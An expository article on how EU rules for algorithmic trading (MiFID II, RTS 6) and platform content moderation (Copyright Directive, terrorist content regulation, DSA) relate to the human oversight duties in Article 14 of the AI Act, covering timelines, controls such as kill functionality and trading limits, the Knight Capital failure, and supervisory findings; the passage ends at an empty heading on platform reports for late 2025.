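# How EU rules on algorithmic trading and online platforms shaped human oversight in the AI Act

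## The three laws and when each was written

Several EU laws give people a role in supervising automated systems, and three matter most here. MiFID II, the EU's main directive on financial markets, sets rules for firms that trade by algorithm. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules for online platforms, many of which use software to find and remove posts. The AI Act covers AI systems across the economy. Its Article 14 requires human oversight of the riskier systems, meaning that people must be able to understand, monitor, override or stop a system while it is in use. Article 26 sets duties for the organisations that use these riskier systems.

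Human oversight has two familiar weaknesses. People tend to rely too heavily on a system's output (automation bias), and a company can produce every document a rule requires without gaining the control the rule is meant to secure (paperwork compliance). It therefore matters whether the AI Act's drafters learned from the trading and platform rules. Drafters can learn only from the record of rules already in use, so the dates of the three laws come first, along with what each one covers.

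### What each law covers

MiFID II (Directive 2014/65/EU) applies to investment firms and trading venues such as stock exchanges. Because it is a directive, each member state had to write its rules into national law, and firms answer to a national supervisor, such as BaFin in Germany. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) coordinates those supervisors and drafts technical rules. The directive defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or quantity of an order with little or no human intervention. Article 17 requires firms that trade this way to keep effective controls over their systems. RTS 6, a more detailed instrument, sets out how they must test, monitor and stop their algorithms.

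The DSA, or Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, applies directly in every member state, as EU regulations do. It binds online intermediaries, from internet access providers to social networks and marketplaces, and larger services have more duties. The strictest duties apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises these and shares part of that work with national authorities, which also supervise the other services.

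The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, mostly treats an AI system as a product that has to be safe before anyone sells or uses it, whereas MiFID II and the DSA regulate certain kinds of business. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act, much as they enforce the rules for toys or machinery. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and some of the systems built on them.

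### How the EU makes such laws

The Commission writes the proposal. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, made up of national ministers, then each decide what changes they want. Negotiators from the three institutions meet in "trilogues" to settle a common text, which Parliament and the Council must both adopt. The finished law opens with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the articles but are not binding by themselves. Most of these steps leave a dated document, so readers can often tell at what stage a phrase entered a law.

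The AI Act took a little over three years from proposal to signature. The Commission proposed it in April 2021. The Council approved its negotiating position in December 2022, according to the National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023). Parliament adopted its own position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the adopted text, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The law's preamble, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), dates Parliament's final position to 13 March 2024 and the Council's decision to 21 May 2024. EUR-Lex, the EU's official legislation database, lists the signature date as 13 June 2024.

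Much of the practical detail is set later, through delegated acts or technical standards. In a delegated act, the Commission supplements or amends less essential parts of a law with permission from Parliament and the Council, which keep the power to object. RTS 6 is a delegated act, so its requirements for trading firms are binding law. The AI Act also provides for delegated acts, but it relies heavily on harmonised standards for the technical content of its requirements. Standards bodies write these at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. A trading firm can therefore read its detailed obligations in the EU's Official Journal, while a company preparing for Article 14 has to wait for a standards body to provide comparable detail.

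### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2014 | Parliament and the Council adopt MiFID II |
| 3 January 2018 | MiFID II begins to apply |
| 15 December 2020 | The Commission proposes the DSA |
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act, with the first version of Article 14 |
| 19 October 2022 | Parliament and the Council adopt the DSA |
| August 2023 | The DSA begins to bind the first very large platforms |
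| December 2023 | Negotiators reach agreement on the AI Act |
| 17 February 2024 | The DSA applies in full |
| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and the Council sign the AI Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the uses in Annex III |
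| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in the products covered by Annex I |

When the Commission published the first version of Article 14, investment firms had worked under MiFID II for more than three years, and supervisors had had time to see which controls worked. The DSA was still a four-month-old proposal that no platform had yet had to follow, so the drafters could borrow its wording but could not know how well it worked in practice. Older EU and national rules also covered some automated moderation, and some of those had a track record. Legislators who later amended Article 14 had hardly more experience of the DSA to draw on. Deloitte (2023), written before Parliament's plenary vote, described the first designations of very large platforms as recent, and those platforms had been subject to the DSA for less than four months when the political agreement was reached in December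 2023.

Given the dates, the AI Act's drafters could have drawn on experience with the trading rules, but almost certainly not on experience with the DSA. The dates alone do not prove that they did.

### Risk categories, providers and deployers

The AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans some practices outright, such as social scoring. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices. The newest ban, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. High-risk systems, the next tier, are legal but must meet a set of requirements that includes Article 14. Below them are systems that carry only transparency duties (a chatbot, for instance, must not pass for a human). The Act adds few or no requirements for the many remaining systems.

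Under the AI Act, a system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex I, which lists product safety laws. An AI system qualifies if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. Medical devices are the usual example. The second is through Annex III, which lists particular uses of AI.

The Act divides responsibility between two main parties, providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. For example, a company that sells CV-sorting software is a provider, and the employer that buys it is a deployer.

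When Parliament called for AI legislation in October 2020, it attached a draft law that used the term "deployer", defined as a person with a controlling or managing function who takes decisions about the deployment and benefits from it (European Parliament, 2020). The Commission's 2021 proposal used "user" instead. The final Act went back to "deployer", with a simpler definition.

The AI Act's division between provider and deployer has no close counterpart in the trading rules, where the investment firm remains responsible for its algorithms whether it wrote or bought them. One company can also hold both roles, because "putting into service" under the AI Act includes supplying a system for one's own use. A bank that builds a credit-scoring model for its own branches is both provider and deployer.

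### What Annex III leaves out

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Within each area, it covers only the uses it names. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, released for consultation in May 2026, call the list exhaustive.

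The AI Act's list of high-risk uses in Annex III includes neither algorithmic trading nor content moderation. Its financial entries cover the creditworthiness of natural persons and the pricing and risk assessment of life and health insurance. Under the draft guidelines, a system that only assesses the creditworthiness of companies is not covered. Point 8(b), the entry closest to the work of platforms, covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. The draft guidelines include AI for targeting political advertisements here, including specialised recommender systems. Classification depends on a system's purpose, so a filter that removes hate speech or fraudulent listings falls outside this entry.

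Earlier drafts came closer to covering both sectors. The annex that Parliament's legal affairs committee drew up in 2020 listed finance as a high-risk sector and brokering as a high-risk use, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament committee on legal affairs says high risk technologies*. Parliament's 2023 amendments to the AI Act would have added the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to Annex III, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *European Union AI amendments approved* (2023). Neither entry is in the Act. The 2023 amendment would have covered only part of moderation anyway, because recommender systems rank and suggest posts, while much of moderation consists of removing them.

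The omission of algorithmic trading from Annex III fits the annex's test, which is based on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A malfunctioning trading algorithm mainly endangers the firm's capital and the orderly working of the market. This does not explain the omission of content moderation, since wrongly removing a post directly affects freedom of expression. Moderation was more likely left out because the DSA, which regulates it, was going through the same institutions at the time, though moderation's absence from Annex III does not prove this.

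Three further points of law narrow or complicate the picture:

- Some trading and moderation software may not be "AI" at all. The Act's definition requires a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) note that not every automated decision-making system meets it. MiFID II has no such threshold, so a simple rule-based algorithm can fall under Article 17 of MiFID II and escape the AI Act entirely.
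- Adding a human does not change a system's category. A provider can claim an exemption for a system on the Annex III list if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task, but the Commission's draft rejects the idea that a requirement for human involvement is enough. Human oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status.
- The Commission can add uses to Annex III by delegated act, but only within the eight existing areas. Trading would be hard to fit into any of them, so bringing it under Article 14 would probably take new legislation.

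Article 14 therefore does not generally govern algorithmic trading or content moderation. An investment bank may well have to comply with it when scoring borrowers or sorting job applications, as may a platform when screening its own recruits, but usually not when the bank is trading or the platform is moderating content. If the older rules influenced Article 14, they would have done so by supplying ideas or wording for a law about other systems.

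The DSA and the AI Act have been formally linked only since 2026, when the EU gave the Commission the powers of a market surveillance authority over AI systems embedded in very large platforms and search engines. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* make the DSA's own risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits the first point of entry for assessing such systems. This link coordinates two finished laws and came five years after the Commission first drafted Article 14, so it is not evidence of where that article came from.

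### When the high-risk duties apply

That regulation is the final form of the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 because preparations for the high-risk rules had fallen behind. Under the original Act, Articles 14 and 26 would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The proposal tied the new start to the availability of standards and other guidance. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the rules for Annex III systems would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that these were available, and those for Annex I systems after twelve months, with a latest start date for each.

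Parliament and the Council dropped the trigger and kept the latest dates, so the high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. It did not change the list of uses in Annex III.

Late standards were a large part of the problem. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce high-risk standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. The others were still in development, so Article 14 had no standard of its own.

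Many systems will also be exempt after the new dates, at least for a while. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly. The recitals of the EU regulation give this exemption a broad scope, allowing a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit to keep selling the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. Systems for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

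As of December 2026, no provider or deployer has had to comply with Article 14 or Article 26 of the AI Act. Firms have been subject to the trading rules for almost nine years, and the largest platforms to the DSA for more than three. So far, the only evidence on how the AI Act's oversight rules will work is their text, their drafting history and research on comparable arrangements.

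## Human control of trading algorithms under MiFID II

Under MiFID II, staff at an investment firm test a trading algorithm, set the limits within which it may trade, watch it while it runs and stop it if it goes wrong. They do not have to approve its orders one by one. Software enforces most of the limits, because an algorithm can send orders far faster than anyone can read them. Staff therefore mostly control the conditions under which the algorithm trades, and only occasionally a single order.

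### Which trading counts as algorithmic

MiFID II's definition of algorithmic trading includes the words "with limited or no human intervention" (consolidated text, EUR-Lex 2025). Read on their own, those words suggest that a firm could avoid the definition by having a trader click to approve each order and then arguing that a human had intervened.

The detailed rules make it hard to argue that a trader's approval stops trading from being algorithmic. Under a delegated regulation, which Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* reproduces in its UK version, human intervention counts as absent or limited if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which gives national supervisors non-binding guidance, treats trading as algorithmic even if a trader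 clicks to approve the order, because a computer still chose the price, timing or quantity. A firm therefore cannot use a person's approval in place of the technical controls.

MiFID II's definition of algorithmic trading excludes, for example, an algorithm that points out an opportunity to a trader, as long as no algorithm then executes the trade. It also excludes simple routers, which only pick the venue for an order, but covers "smart" routers, which set other parameters as well. These exceptions leave out little professional trading, since ESMA regards trading without algorithms as unusual among professionals today.

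The directive also singles out high-frequency trading, in which a system initiates and executes individual orders very quickly and without human intervention. Firms that trade this way must keep accurate, time-sequenced records of every order they place, including those they cancel.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%. To guard against such events, Article 17 of MiFID II requires firms to have controls that stop their trading systems from creating or contributing to a disorderly market.

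The second failure hit a single firm, Knight Capital, a market maker that stood ready to buy and sell shares throughout the day. In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code in its router, the program that sent its orders to the market, and the code went into use on 1 August. Finextra, a financial technology news service, traces part of the trouble to a defect dating from 2005, when Knight moved a section of the router's code. The new software triggered that defect, and the router stopped detecting when orders had been filled and kept sending more.

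In the first 45 minutes of trading, the router sent more than 4 million orders, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to the regulator's announcement, reproduced in CLMR's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, as Courthouse News reported from the regulator's order. Knight lost more than $460 million on these unwanted positions. A group of investors saved it from bankruptcy, and it later merged with Getco, another trading firm.

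Before the market opened, one of Knight's internal systems sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that named the router and identified an error, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and did not act on them that day. Once trading began, orders kept going out while technology staff looked for the fault. Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, adds that the firm's risk-monitoring tool was not linked to order entry. Orders could therefore continue after Knight had passed its own capital thresholds.

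The US had adopted a rule in 2010 that required firms like Knight to have controls against such errors. Knight still did not have working controls, and the SEC brought its first case under the rule against the firm.

A draft of Article 17 came out in October 2011, ten months before Knight's loss, so that loss cannot explain why the EU has the article. *Market-making obligations and algorithmic trading systems*, a report on the UK government's website, quotes the draft's requirement that an algorithmic strategy operate continuously throughout a venue's trading hours. This requirement fits badly with a duty to stop when something goes wrong. The final article limits it to firms that use algorithms for market making, which must be active for a specified share of trading hours rather than all of them, except in exceptional circumstances.

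The EU wrote the detailed rules, RTS 6, after Knight's loss. Several of its provisions address the kinds of failures that occurred at Knight, but this does not prove that the loss prompted them.

### Staff, testing and first deployment

Article 17 is written in general terms. The UK's legislation website preserves the version in force when the Commission proposed the AI Act, under the title *Authorisation and operating conditions for investment firms*. That version requires effective systems and risk controls, suitable trading limits, full testing and proper monitoring, and never uses the word "human". Firms must also tell their supervisor that they trade by algorithm, and the supervisor can ask for a description of their strategies, limits and controls. The EU has since linked the article's first paragraph to its newer rules on digital resilience, but the basic duties remain.

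RTS 6, formally the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), requires a firm to employ enough staff who understand its algorithms and trading strategies, know how to test and monitor them, and know the firm's legal obligations. The firm must specify the skills these staff need, keep those skills current through training, and evaluate them regularly.

Compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the law, need only a general understanding of how the algorithms work. But they must be in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical detail, and must always be able to reach whoever can use the kill functionality, which cancels the firm's orders in an emergency. Staff responsible for risk and compliance in algorithmic trading also need the skills to follow up automatic alerts and enough authority to challenge the traders.

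RTS 6 requires a firm to test an algorithm away from its live systems. The firm must check that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, keeps working when markets are under stress and lets staff switch it off where necessary. A separate conformance test checks that the algorithm communicates correctly with the trading venue. Someone designated by senior management then authorises deployment. For every later material change to the software, the firm records what changed and when, who made the change and who approved it.

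Most of the testing rules do not apply to an algorithm that only makes investment decisions and leaves people to execute the orders manually. The human role reduces the firm's duties in this case because a person carries out the trade instead of approving one prepared by the software.

A firm has the same obligations under MiFID II when it buys its trading software from a supplier, and it needs to know enough about the system to meet them itself. ESMA adds in its 2026 briefing that contracts should let the firm suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent.

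Before deploying a tested algorithm, the firm sets limits on the number of financial instruments traded, the price, value and number of orders, the positions built up and the number of venues used. The recitals of RTS 6 call for cautious limits and closer monitoring at this stage, even if the algorithm has already worked well on another venue. After deployment, the firm tests as part of an annual self-assessment whether its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

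### Automatic limits

Once the algorithm is live, its orders must pass pre-trade controls before they reach the market. A price collar blocks any order outside a set price range. Other controls cap the value and size of an order and the number of messages the firm may send to a venue. RTS 6 also requires the firm to automatically block or cancel any order that might breach the firm's own risk thresholds. Knight's systems did not link monitoring to order entry in this way.

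Another control, the execution throttle, counts how many times the firm has applied a trading strategy. After a set number of repetitions, the system disables itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Stopping has to be fast, so it is automated, but the staff member can wait for an explanation before restarting the system.

A firm can override its controls to send a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function has to verify the request, and a designated individual has to authorise it. This is one of the few points in the regime where people examine a single order, and they do so only after the software has blocked it.

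### Monitoring and the five-second alert

The trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it in real time while it is trading. The firm's risk management function, or another independent risk control function, must do the same. That function must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader's decisions. The head of a trading desk is not independent of the desk's traders, according to ESMA, and an IT department lacks the powers and tools to challenge them.

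The monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that causes it. RTS 6 sets no specific time limit for the human response, but it requires staff to respond "in a timely manner" and the firm to take remedial action as soon as possible. Its recitals allow for a reasonable level of efficiency and expense in doing so. Supervisors and trading venues must be able to contact the monitoring staff at all times, and the firm must periodically test its contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours.

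In a hypothetical case, a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each worth €2,000. The alert appears after five seconds, just within the legal limit, when 5,000 orders worth €10 million have already gone out. The trader takes another 20 seconds to read the alert, find the algorithm and stop it. By then the firm has sent 25,000 orders worth €50 million.

If the firm has a throttle that disables the system after 500 repeated executions, each sending one order, the algorithm stops after half a second. By then it has sent orders worth €1 million, and the trader has not yet seen an alert. The order rate in this example is invented, but Knight's router sent orders faster on average. At such speeds, firms have to rely on automatic limits to stop the algorithm. People are better suited to monitoring for problems that build up slowly or stay within the limits, and to deciding what should happen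 after an automatic stop.

### Stopping an algorithm

RTS 6 requires firms to have a kill functionality that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all connected venues in an emergency. This is the closest equivalent in the trading rules to the stop function in Article 14 of the AI Act, but it only cancels orders, and an algorithm that is still running could send new ones straight away. RTS 6 therefore also requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm or the whole trading system without causing disorder in the market.

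Knight's loss shows why authority to stop a system may not be enough. Its staff were working on the problem but had not found the source, and the router kept sending orders. A person in that situation can shut down everything, including algorithms that are working properly and may be managing the firm's existing positions, or keep looking for the fault while the losses grow. Shutting everything down is often safer, but it is expensive if the alarm is false, and the person has to decide within seconds.

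RTS 6 makes the choice easier. The firm must be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order it has sent, so staff can trace a flood of orders to its source even if they do not yet know the cause. The firm must also have a policy on when to use the kill functionality, so staff do not have to work out the criteria during the emergency.

Neither measure can undo a completed trade. Knight lost money on shares it had already bought and sold, and cancelling its remaining orders would have left those positions in place. A firm's plans must therefore cover how it will manage outstanding positions as well as outstanding orders.

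After trades go through, the firm continuously assesses its exposure to market and credit risk. It also compares its own trading logs with records from venues, brokers and others, in real time if those records arrive in real time. If one of these checks reveals a problem, the firm may have to adjust the algorithm, shut it down or withdraw from the market in an orderly way. Separate surveillance software checks for signs of market manipulation and can work more slowly than the live monitoring. Its alerts are due at the start of the next trading day, or at the end of that day if the process is partly manual.

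### What trading venues must do

A firm can stop only its own orders and those of clients who trade through it. Article 48 of MiFID II makes trading venues responsible for stopping the whole market. Venues must reject orders that exceed set price or volume thresholds or are clearly erroneous. They must be able to halt or restrict trading in an emergency, or when a price moves sharply within a short period. In exceptional cases, they must also be able to cancel, change or correct completed transactions, which no trading firm can do to its own trades.

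The venue must also require its members to test their algorithms and provide environments for doing so. It must be able to slow the flow of orders when its systems approach capacity, and to limit how many orders a member sends for each trade the member completes. Members must flag orders that come from algorithms and identify the algorithm and the people who initiated each order, so that supervisors can trace it.

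Trading halts, like a firm's own limits, depend mainly on parameters that people set in advance. The venue has to adjust these parameters to the liquidity of each type of asset (how easily traders can buy or sell it without moving its price). Under the current text, supervisors can also take measures to restore order if a sharp price movement has made a market disorderly and the venue has not halted trading. In April 2025 ESMA proposed a new technical standard for venues that includes provisions on trading halts, according to RegAlert's *Final Report on SI notification, volume cap and circuit breakers* (2025).

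The duties on firms and trading venues overlap on purpose. An erroneous order should be checked against the firm's limits before the venue's, and ESMA warns firms not to rely solely on the venue's limits.

### What supervisors have found

According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA publishes MiFID II review report on algorithmic trading* (2021), ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2021) found no fundamental problems and concluded that the regime had met its objectives overall. The law firm Linklaters's summary says the main recommendations concerned who should fall under the rules and who should need a licence. ESMA published the review in September 2021, five months after the Commission proposed the AI Act, so its conclusions could have reached the legislators who amended Article 14 but not the officials who first drafted it.

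More detailed evidence about staff comes from the UK, whose rules derive from the EU text. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial markets regulator, defines RTS 6 in its *MiFID RTS 6* as the UK version of the Commission's regulation. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten principal trading firms, which mainly trade with their own money.

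All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. They introduced new algorithms slowly and in phases, and some began with small pilot trades that they examined closely. The FCA was more critical of the human side of the controls. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about algorithmic trading to challenge it properly, and some had a weak understanding of the pre-trade and post-trade controls. Some firms had not clearly established who was responsible for those controls. Some lists of algorithms did not name the people approved to operate them, which could delay the response to an emergency like Knight's.

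Firms also varied in how well they tested their algorithms. Some put significant resources into simulations and added new episodes of market stress as they occurred. Others ran simple simulations or did not appear to consider a wide range of market conditions. Firms that used algorithms from outside suppliers relied on the suppliers' simulations, and some had a poor technical understanding of how the supplier had developed the software. Under RTS 6, firms that use outside suppliers are still fully responsible for testing.

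The FCA also found cases in which a few employees had to deal with a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse. This shows that a firm's software can produce more alerts than its staff can handle. It does not show that live monitoring was understaffed, because staff investigate these alerts after the event.

The FCA reviewed a small sample of ten firms, using their own assessments and supporting documents, followed by data requests and meetings. It required formal attestations from two of them to make sure that they improved, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request. Neither the published review nor ESMA's 2026 briefing gives figures on how quickly staff responded to live alerts or how often they stopped the right algorithm, so neither provides a measure of human performance to compare with the five-second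 rule.

A flash crash on Nordic markets in May 2022, which followed a trading error at Citigroup, prompted the ESMA briefing. In 2024 ESMA and the national supervisors examined pre-trade controls across the EU. These controls have to work when people are too slow to react. Most firms had built them into their trading and risk management, but their practices often differed and were not always robust. These findings are less reassuring than the FCA's.

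ESMA distinguishes between hard blocks, which RTS 6 requires, and soft blocks, which ESMA strongly recommends. A hard block stops an order that exceeds a set limit. A trader must not be able to bypass it by changing the setting or splitting the order into smaller ones, and ESMA does not count a block as hard if the trader or the trading desk can override it. A soft block warns the trader at a lower threshold, and the trader may override it. ESMA recommends that overriding it take some active effort, such as re-entering the order details, which makes it harder to dismiss the warning without reading it.

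Limits can also fail when firms apply them only to individual orders. Algorithms often split a large "parent" order into many small "child" orders, each of which may pass a size limit even when the total should not. ESMA expects firms to check the parent order, the child orders and their running total, partly to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop.

AI makes testing harder because a model that the firm keeps recalibrating can drift from the version it tested. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, but ESMA applies the existing duties to it. ESMA wants firms to guard against small adjustments that add up to a material change without a new test, and it lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes that should make firms consider retesting. Compliance staff must have a general understanding of the firm's algorithms, and ESMA concludes from this rule that the algorithms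 should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

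## Human involvement in automated content moderation under EU law

Content moderation means finding posts that break the law or a platform's own rules and deciding what to do about them. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the official reports of the eight largest social media platforms in the EU for the second half of 2025. In those six months, the platforms took almost 800 million actions on their own initiative to enforce their terms and conditions, each a separate decision about a post, advertisement or account.

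Platforms face a different control task from trading firms, which mainly have to control how an algorithm behaves as a whole. A wrongly removed post mainly harms the person who wrote it, however well the software handled everyone else's posts. That person needs someone to review the decision and correct it. A platform can usually do this by restoring the post, whereas a trading firm cannot reverse its own completed trades. But a late correction may be worth little, for example if the post was about an election that has since taken place.

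Trading firms also have more reason than platforms to catch their own mistakes. A faulty trading algorithm can ruin the firm that runs it, as happened to Knight Capital. A platform loses very little when it removes one lawful post, so EU law lets the affected user challenge the removal. Under the DSA, a person who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up.

Stopping the software helps less in moderation than in trading. A trading firm that halts a runaway algorithm prevents further losses, but a platform that switches off a filter may leave illegal posts online. The EU's main moderation laws have no equivalent of the kill functionality in RTS 6 and rely instead on human review, disclosure and, for the largest platforms, risk assessment.

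### Human review of copyright removals

Article 17 of the European Union's 2019 Copyright Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/790*) makes certain platforms liable for copyrighted works that their users upload without permission. To escape liability, a platform without a licence must show that it made "best efforts" to obtain one and to block works that rightholders have identified. It must also remove a work quickly after a well-founded notice and try to prevent new uploads of it. The article does not mention filters, but a large platform could hardly comply without software that compares uploads with a library of protected works.

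Content-recognition software can recognise a song in a video but is much worse at telling whether the video is a pirated copy or a parody. Article 17 of the Copyright Directive protects parody, along with quotation, criticism, review, caricature and pastiche. Article 17(9) therefore requires platforms to have a complaint procedure, and decisions to block or remove uploads "shall be subject to human review".

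The human review requirement in Article 17 could mean that a person must check every removal, or only the removals that users dispute. It appears in a sentence about handling complaints, which supports the narrower reading. The EU's Court of Justice also treated human review as part of the complaint procedure when it upheld Article 17 against a challenge by Poland. On that reading, a filter may block a parody, and a person reviews the decision only if the uploader complains. Uploaders who do not know that the law protects parody, or do not think a complaint is worth the trouble, would get no human review.

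Article 17(9) requires platforms to process complaints without undue delay, but the directive sets no qualifications for reviewers and no minimum time for examining a case. It also has no rule on whether reviewers may see the filter's result before forming a view. Member states had until June 2021 to write the directive into national law, so when the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its drafters had little experience of how the clause worked in practice.

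### Oversight and verification of terrorist content measures

The EU adopted its regulation on terrorist content, *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), on 29 April 2021, eight days after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Negotiators had settled the regulation's wording before that proposal. The regulation is best known for letting national authorities order a platform to remove terrorist content within one hour. In those cases an official has already judged the content, and the platform mostly has to carry out the order.

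Article 5 of the regulation covers content that platforms look for themselves, and applies once a national authority has decided that a platform is "exposed" to terrorist content, for instance because it received two or more final removal orders in the previous 12 months. The platform must then take measures against such content, but it can choose which ones, and the authority cannot oblige it to use automated tools. If the platform uses technical measures, it must provide safeguards, "in particular through human oversight and verification", to ensure accuracy and avoid removing material that is not terrorist content. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights also describes human oversight of these tools as mandatory.

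A filter might flag footage of a bombing that could be propaganda on one account and part of a news report on another. The regulation excludes journalistic, educational, artistic and research material from its definition of terrorist content, so a person has to consider who posted the footage and why.

The copyright clause requires human review of decisions, in practice disputed ones. Article 5 requires human oversight of the technical measure itself, so the platform must provide it even if no user complains. The regulation does not define "oversight" or "verification", but a natural reading is that oversight means following how the filter performs in general and verification means checking particular results. Together, these two duties are closer than the copyright clause to the monitoring that RTS 6 requires of trading firms.

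The terrorist content regulation also lets a public authority check a platform's human oversight. An exposed platform must report to the authority on its measures within three months and then every year. According to the recitals, the report should let the authority determine whether a platform that uses automated means has "the necessary capacity for human oversight and verification". This capacity depends on staff and resources, which the Copyright Directive does not address. But the regulation does not specify how many people a platform needs, what they must know, or how many of the filter's results they must verify.

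### What the DSA tells users about automation

The DSA covers moderation of all types of content. The final text published by the Council of the European Union does not require a person to take part in the first decision about a post, so software may find, assess and remove it. The platform must disclose the automation and give the user a way to challenge the result.

Article 16 lets anyone report content they consider illegal. The platform must decide on the report diligently and objectively and inform the person who made it of the decision. If the platform used automated means to process or decide on the report, it must disclose this in its reply.

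Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform to send users a statement of reasons when it removes their post, makes it less visible, stops payments for it or suspends their account. Where relevant, the statement must say whether software found the post and what part software played in the decision. The user can then see whether a moderator has already considered the post's context. If software both found the post and made the decision, that may not happen until the user complains. Platforms need not send a statement if they lack the user's contact details or if the content is deceptive commercial material posted in high volume, such as spam.

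Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain free of charge. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and forbids them to rely solely on automated means. Software may therefore prepare or recommend an outcome, and the article does not clearly require a qualified person to read every complaint.

The text thus requires human involvement only at the complaint stage, but platforms may need it earlier to meet their other duties. Enarsson (2025), in *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised*, compares the EU's recent moderation rules and concludes that they in effect require a mix of automation and human oversight. Platforms must act quickly on very large amounts of content, which favours software, but they must also consider context, which software handles less well.

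### Reports, staffing and risk assessments

Article 15 requires intermediaries, apart from most small firms, to publish a report on their moderation at least once a year, because individual notices cannot show how well a filter works overall. The report must describe the purposes for which the company uses automated means and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". It must also cover the safeguards the company applies, the training and assistance it gives moderators, and the number of complaints that led it to reverse a decision.

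Very large platforms have to report every six months and in more detail. Article 42 requires them to state how many people they assign to moderation for each official EU language, including those who handle complaints and reports of illegal content. They must also describe these people's qualifications, language skills, training and support, and break down the accuracy of their automated systems by language. Without these breakdowns, a platform could publish a good average even if its filter performed badly in Estonian and none of its moderators could read the language.

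Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act are the closest to the algorithmic trading rules, because they deal with the service as a whole. A very large platform must assess the systemic risks from its service at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to freedom of expression, so the platform has to consider both what its moderation misses and what it wrongly removes. It must also take regional and linguistic differences into account.

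The platform must then adopt reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it has found. Under Article 35, these may include changing moderation procedures, adjusting moderation resources, and testing and adapting algorithms. If a platform discovers that its hate speech filter often removes harmless posts in one language, it could retrain the filter, raise the confidence level required to remove a post, or hire people who speak the language. Article 35 leaves that choice to the platform, whereas RTS 6 gives trading firms much less freedom because it prescribes particular controls.

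A risk assessment can also reveal errors that complaints would not. Reviewing a complaint may restore one post while the filter keeps wrongly removing thousands of similar posts. The DSA does not expressly require platforms to correct a filter after a successful complaint, but a very large platform that ignored a clear pattern of errors would struggle to show that its measures were effective.

### What platforms reported for late 2025

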